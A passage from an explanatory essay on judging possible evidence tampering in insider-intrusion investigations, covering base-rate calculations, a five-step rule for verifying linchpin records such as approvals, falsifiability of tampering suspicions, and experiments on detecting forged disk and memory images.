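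Training may help analysts use probabilities consistently. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* cites an earlier experiment by Mandel in which intelligence analysts gave probabilities for two alternatives and then chose between them. The share who always chose the alternative they had called more probable rose from 53 percent before a short course in Bayesian reasoning to 83 percent after it. However, nobody was trying to deceive the analysts, and choices that match an analyst's estimates can still be wrong if the estimates are bad.

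### Genuine work can produce the same matrix

As the constructed case showed, an honest engineer with a real approval can produce the same four rows with the same ratings. The assumed probabilities show how often that would happen. Suppose a company looks into 10,000 unexplained jobs by administrators, and 1 percent are intrusions. Suppose also that 60 percent of intrusions and 20 percent of benign jobs leave an archive of sensitive files, which gives the ratio of 3. The number of cases with an archive, an approval and no transfer record would then be:

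- intrusions: 100 × 0.6 × 0.314 × 0.55 ≈ 10
- benign jobs: 9,900 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 1,505

The investigator would see about 1,515 identical matrices, ten of them from intrusions. Using the ordinary inconsistency score, the investigator would close every case as benign and miss all ten intrusions. With a weight of 0.4 on the approval, intrusion would rank first in every case, so the investigator would catch the ten and wrongly suspect 1,505 honest engineers. The weight can't separate the two groups because it reflects how easily the register can be forged, which is the same whether or not there was an intrusion. Deleting one item at a time wouldn't separate them either, because it would identify the approval as the linchpin in all 1,515 cases.

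The calculation with tampering gives each case a 0.7 percent probability of being an intrusion. Given the assumptions, that is correct for the group as a whole, but it doesn't show which ten cases are the intrusions. No formula could separate them from the other 1,505, because all the cases have the same inputs. Picking some of these matrices at random would only change the mixture of misses and false alarms.

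The repairs leave the benign hypothesis ranked first, but they can still help the investigator decide whether to look outside the matrix. Suppose checking an approval takes 20 minutes and always exposes a false story. Checking all 1,515 cases would take 505 hours, or nearly 50 hours for each intrusion caught. Most companies would probably spend that time to stop a theft of sensitive files. An investigator who ignored tampering would estimate about 4,200 hours per intrusion and might reasonably decide not to check.

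### Checking linchpins before closing a case

A company could turn this into a rule for closing cases:

1. Delete each item in turn, then each source, and note every deletion that changes which hypothesis ranks first. Add any expected record that the search failed to find, and note whether it would change the ranking.
2. For each linchpin, ask whether the account under suspicion could have written, altered or erased the record.
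3. If it could, compare the record with an independent one.
4. If they disagree, escalate the case to someone with the time and authority to investigate further.
5. If there is no independent record, mark the case as unresolved and escalate it. Don't close it as benign.

In the running example, the investigator could call the manager named on the approval, using a number from a source the intruder couldn't edit. If the manager never approved the job, the −2 disappears and intrusion leads. An outside provider's log of the transfer alone would also put intrusion ahead, so an intruder who tampered with both records would have to escape both checks.

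The procedure differs most from ordinary ACH in its fifth rule, which stops the investigator from treating an unverifiable approval as verified just because nobody can contradict it. The rule can also create a lot of work. If one in five of the 1,515 cases has no independent record, someone senior receives about 303 cases, of which two are intrusions. A company could reduce the burden by ranking the cases by how sensitive the files are, or by restricting each account until its owner confirms the work in person. It should also treat a high number of such cases as a reason to keep better records, because investigators can't make up for missing logs by reasoning about the case afterwards.

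*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* already suggests, in step 6, returning to original sources, and it tells analysts to report which assumptions the conclusion depends on. The rule makes both compulsory for linchpins. A verdict might then read "benign, provided the register is intact; not confirmed with the manager", which gives a reviewer a much clearer idea of what to do next than "authorised activity, approval on file".

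A dispute between the World Anti-Doping Agency and its Russian counterpart shows what a serious check of this kind involves. Vanini and colleagues describe how examiners who suspected tampering with a database recovered older copies and compared the versions to find added, deleted or altered rows. The examiners also searched for remains of deleted records and compared timestamps in the database with those on the file system to detect backdating. In its 2020 judgment, the Court of Arbitration for Sport credited advanced digital forensics with uncovering the extent of the tampering, according to *Reasoning about artefact tampering* (Neale, Kennedy and Nuseibeh, 2026). This is good evidence that earlier copies can expose altered records, but a night-time login would rarely justify an investigation on this scale.

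The best evidence for language models comes from HunterAgent, which produced far fewer false links when a rule-based checker reviewed the model's suggestions than when the model checked them itself. But HunterAgent reconstructed known attacks, so its results don't show how many innocent jobs such a checker would escalate, or whether it would stop a model from closing the running example. The five rules above haven't been tested with people either.

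### Can anything disprove tampering?

A serious objection is that no evidence can ever clear an account if any record that clears it might be false and any missing record might have existed. The intrusion hypothesis then becomes unfalsifiable, which is what Heuer feared about analysts who see deception everywhere. Analysts would also receive so many false alarms that they might start closing them without looking, which would help intruders.

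The best answer is to replace the general suspicion that the records may be false, which predicts nothing, with a specific one, such as "an intruder used this account to file the approval after copying the files." This predicts that the entry reached the register late, that it came from this account and that the usual request and notification are missing. An investigator can check each prediction, and any that fails counts against the suspicion.

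Suppose such a search finds traces of forgery in 80 percent of forged approvals and apparent traces in 5 percent of genuine ones. An investigator who starts with a 41 percent probability of forgery, as in the calculation from even odds, would lower it to about 13 percent after a clean search and raise it to about 92 percent after a suspicious one. The search can therefore count against the forgery hypothesis as well as for it, which is what falsifiability requires when evidence is not conclusive.

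The part of the objection about false alarms still holds, though. Applied to the 1,515 identical cases, the same search would flag about eight of the ten intrusions and 75 of the honest jobs. Fewer than one flagged case in ten would be an intrusion, so an analyst who treated a flag as proof of forgery would be wrong most of the time. That rate is still far better than one in 146, and 83 cases are few enough for a second, slower check.

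Neale and colleagues set out more precisely which traces to expect. They classify the destruction of records by whether it is visible, meaning that it leaves its own trace, and whether it is complete, meaning that it removes every record of the original event. Their example is an electronic door lock that keeps a text log and a database. Switching the lock to administrator mode adds a line to the log and updates a time in the database. If someone erases only the line, the database still shows that the switch happened, so an investigator who knows that a switch always changes both can tell that the line is missing.

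Investigators can therefore look for signs of the tampering itself or for gaps in the records that an event normally leaves. If the destruction is both invisible and complete, they have nothing to find, and the reply to the objection fails. Neale and colleagues suspect that such destruction is very hard to achieve on an ordinary desktop computer, which records the same event in many places, but may be easier on simpler devices. Searching for traces can never disprove perfect tampering, so to keep the search from going on forever, an investigator needs to decide in advance which traces and independent records to check, and accept the benign verdict if they show nothing suspicious.

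Stech and Elsässer describe another kind of trace, based on R. V. Jones's recommendation to look at how much observations vary as well as at their average. If a manager's real approvals arrive anywhere between ten minutes and three days before a job, a series that always arrives exactly one hour before would look odd, even though one hour is normal. This check needs several false records, so it wouldn't help with a single false approval.

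Experiments on forged computer evidence suggest that people who search for traces of tampering often find them. In *Controlled experiments in digital evidence tampering*, Freiling and Hösch (2018) asked graduate students to alter a copy of a disk so that it looked as if someone had visited a website and downloaded images. The same students then tried to tell forged copies from originals. In a talk about the results, *How Trustworthy Is Digital Evidence?* (Forensic Focus), the researchers reported that the students identified every forgery.

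They also made one false accusation. The student who made it had spent more time on the analysis than almost anyone else, and had found log entries showing that time synchronisation was switched off. This seemed impossible on a normal computer, so the student concluded that the disk was a forgery. The researchers never worked out why the entries were there, but were sure that tampering had not caused them. Even a computer that nobody has tampered with contains many oddities, and a longer search turns up more of them.

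*Tampering with Digital Evidence is Hard* (Schneider, Wolf and Freiling, 2020) repeated the idea with copies of computer memory and included forensic professionals. The analysts detected most of the forgeries but missed some. Later rounds were much larger, according to Forensic Focus' *Prudent Design Principles for Digital Tampering Experiments*, with 66 participants analysing 183 copies in 2019 and 42 participants analysing 101 in 2021.

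These results are encouraging for the fourth repair, but they probably overstate how well it would work in a busy security team. The participants knew that some copies were forged, and their only task was to find them. The forgers had to make a complete disk or memory image look consistent, whereas the intruder in the running example only has to add an approval and remove a transfer. Occasional false accusations also do little damage in an experiment with many forgeries, but with ten intrusions in 1,515 cases, the same error rate would make most alarms false.

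Software could do some of the searching, but little of it is ready to use. Neale and colleagues cite an earlier review that found 27 published techniques for recognising tampering. None had an implementation that practitioners could download, and none was in the common forensic toolkits. For now, an investigator who wants to check the approval will mostly have to do it by hand.
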